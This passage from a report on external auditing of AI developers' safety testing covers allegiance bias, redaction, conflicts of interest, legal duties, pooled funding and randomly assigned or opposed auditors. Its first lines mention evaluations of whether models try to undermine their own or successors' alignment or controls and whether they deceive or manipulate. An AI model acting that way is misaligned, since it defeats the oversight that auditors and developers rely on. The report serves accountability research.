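| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Four months | Public reports; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays; Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work |
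| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks | Public findings; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

OpenAI's terms appear much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but considers the assessors credible and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

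### Which audit steps could they carry out?

Each of these arrangements would allow some steps of the audit, though none was designed to measure allegiance bias. METR's team at Anthropic is best placed to find tests that the company ran but didn't publish. It could probably also rerun Anthropic's tests and design its own. Its main constraint may be time, since grading 1,000 answers would take all six staff nearly two weeks at the rate estimated earlier.

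Transluce's agreement is well suited to blind rescoring and reruns because it covers OpenAI's own tests. But it covers only alignment tests, and Transluce would also need capability tests to separate the effects of familiarity from the effects of having a stake in the results. Apollo will design its own tests and can follow a model through training, so it could discover whether OpenAI's methods are too weak to bring out bad behaviour.

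METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle run the same protocol on both companies' models and serve as the neutral third lab in a crossed design. The companies would still have to test each other's models and let METR publish the scores.

Redaction could defeat the purpose of an audit even when the auditors have good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe them in general terms. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

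A company's right to redact doesn't always have this effect. METR ran an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also approved what non-public information it could disclose. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

An audit for allegiance bias is unusually vulnerable to redaction because its main result is a comparison of two numbers. Suppose a developer publishes a harmful-response rate of 2.0% and blind rescoring gives 2.6%. If the developer redacts the second figure, the auditor may still say that the published rate was "somewhat low", but readers can't calculate the gap or compare it with other companies' gaps. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive material, with the evaluator deciding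 whether a redaction merely hides bad news. For an audit of scores, the auditor and developer could agree in advance that the rates may never be redacted.

Delays do less harm if the auditor eventually publishes results for the version it first tested. If the company fixes the model during the delay and the auditor publishes only the new result, the public can't tell whether the original figure was biased.

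### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Anthropic says it can't publish all of its safety evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators may also come across secrets unrelated to their assessment. Charnock and colleagues add that companies worry about legal trouble or bad publicity if evaluators find wrongdoing, and about the staff time an assessment takes.

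Security is a reasonable concern, since attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers tried and failed to reach METR's internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

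These risks justify controlling what auditors take off site more than limiting what they can see there. Companies can vet auditors beforehand, supervise them during visits and keep them away from unrelated projects. Fear of bad publicity is harder to accept as a reason for restricting auditors, because finding unflattering facts is part of their job.

Outsiders also know less about the model. The six-day investigation at OpenAI shows how much that can matter. More time and help from the company's engineers would reduce the problem, but an auditor that relies on those engineers may also adopt their assumptions about which prompts are fair or which failures don't count.

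### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a legal duty to use outside evaluators. Companies that sign it must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as Charnock and colleagues quote it. According to Brundage and colleagues, this duty depends on whether a company can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

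American states mostly rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies mainly on developers' own safety plans and incident reports.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer laws on independent verification. Of those already enacted, only Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory. It requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, by auditors who are competent and financially independent of them. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. A bill in Congress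 would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months.

The Illinois audit checks whether a company has complied with the law, whose requirements include publishing a safety framework. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company followed its procedures without checking whether its scores were right.

### What the auditors have to gain

Dependence on developers is the most obvious source of bias. Because developers take part voluntarily, an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can discourage unwelcome findings even if payment doesn't depend on the result. They also note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. This limit would be hard to meet because few companies build the most advanced models. An evaluator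 whose income came equally from five developers would get 20% from each.

Personal ties could also matter. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Supervisors who work inside banks have legal authority that embedded evaluators lack, though Amodei had compared the two.

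People also move between developers and evaluators, and many experts own shares in AI companies. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require waiting periods for moves in either direction. OpenAI's agreements also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Strict rules would shrink an already small pool of auditors, since only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on this kind of safety testing.

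Auditors can also have an incentive to report alarming results, since frightening findings may bring a safety organisation more donations, attention and work. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Seven weeks later, Apollo announced its own embedded pilot with OpenAI. It also offers a product for monitoring AI. The argument may well be right, but Apollo benefits if people accept it.

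The same is true of some proposals for reform. The people who wrote the auditing paper with Brundage included staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could expect more work if auditing became standard. Kalkar and three colleagues complain that evaluators pay too much attention to catastrophic risks and too little to everyday harms. All four have posts at the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also work at Humane Intelligence, so they too have an interest in how the field develops.

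Social ties between evaluators and developers could bias an audit in either direction. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, including similar beliefs about the dangers of AI. An evaluator might be lenient because they have friends among a company's engineers, but also quick to see a threat because they share the belief that AI is very dangerous. Evaluators and staff could also overlook harms that neither group finds interesting.

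Government institutes don't need developers' fees. The UK's institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models. A government may also want its own country's companies to look safe and foreign ones to look dangerous, or may want to keep a model's useful hacking ability secret.

### Evidence from hired experts

An experiment in forensic psychology shows that being hired by one side can change an expert's judgment. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with two standard risk tools. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

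Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of up to 0.85. At that size, the average score from the prosecution's side would exceed about 80% of the scores from the defence's side. The gap was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which relies heavily on judgment, than on a tool based mostly on the offender's record.

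In a real trial, lawyers can look for experts who already agree with them, which usually complicates research on allegiance. The experiment ruled this out because the researchers assigned the experts to sides and gave them all the same files. Something about working for a side therefore changed the scores. AI auditors might behave differently, particularly when a program marks the answers. But when they have to judge whether a reply was harmful or a scenario was realistic, the experiment is a good reason not to let either a developer or its critics choose the only auditor.

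### Auditors that companies don't choose

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show what can happen when companies choose who checks them. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay AI auditors, including payment by insurers, by customers in high-risk industries, or from a fund managed by a regulator. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

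Kalkar and colleagues work out a pooled fund in more detail. By law, developers would pay into it according to how much evaluation their models needed. Qualified evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and an independent administrator would choose one on merit or in rotation and pay it from the fund. A developer could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but couldn't pick a replacement.

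Evaluators would be paid for finishing agreed stages of work, whatever they found, which should reduce the incentive to be either alarming or lenient. If a developer withheld important evidence, the evaluator could report that there was too little to reach a conclusion, so the developer wouldn't pass by keeping it secret. Part of the fund would pay for a second team to examine disputed findings. Most of the organizations this plan needs don't exist yet.

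Auditors can depend on others for more than money. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied who designed each test in 12 African evaluation projects and who controlled the computing, data, funding and access to models. Teams that controlled only the design had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

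Government institutes divided the work in a similar way in their joint tests. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 test of AI agents, but according to the published reports, the institutes leading the exercise ran them. Canada has no documented role in running models either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern.

The pooled fund would remove only some of this dependence. METR's staff work on Anthropic's equipment and would still do so if somebody else paid them. To repeat a test without the company's permission, auditors would also need their own computing budget and a legal right to use the model.

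### Random assignment and opposed auditors

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors. Suppose auditors' leniency varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log odds. A developer that can identify and hire the most lenient of five will get a result about 0.23 log odds more favourable than the average auditor's (1.16 × 0.2), an odds ratio of about 1.26. With random assignment, this advantage averages zero. Repeated assignments would also help reveal which auditors are unusually lenient or harsh, because the safer and riskier models would be spread among them by chance.

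There is good evidence that a reform of this kind can work in another field. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut pollution.

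The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also simpler than rechecking a judgment about deception. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar check on AI evaluators, in which simulated cases are hidden among their ordinary work. Planted models could serve as those cases.

Random assignment can't remove a bias that all the auditors share. If everyone in the pool depends on the same few developers, or holds the same views about AI risk, the audit will reach much the same result whoever is drawn. If the pool is small, excluding everyone with a conflict of interest might also leave only one or two qualified teams.

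Using two auditors with opposed views would address shared bias more directly. The developer could nominate one team and its critics the other, and both would grade the same transcripts. Simply averaging their results would be a mistake, because a team could then move the answer by exaggerating. If the developer's team finds a harmful-response rate of 3% and the critics' team finds 6%, averaging in log odds gives about 4.3%. If the critics' team reports 10% instead, the average rises to about 5.5%, although the transcripts haven't changed.

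A better use of the two teams would be to find the answers they disagree on. If they graded 1,000 answers and disagreed on 60, a third team that didn't know whose model it was judging could settle those 60. At eight minutes an answer, this would take one grader eight hours. The two teams might still make the same mistake on some of the other 940, so the third team should also check a random sample of those.

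Opposed auditors are less useful for finding out which tests a company left unpublished. That work requires confidential records, and a company has good reason to worry about giving them to a team chosen by its critics. The auditors also can't be blinded to which company the records come from. A randomly assigned team with a fixed term and guaranteed access would probably be more practical here.
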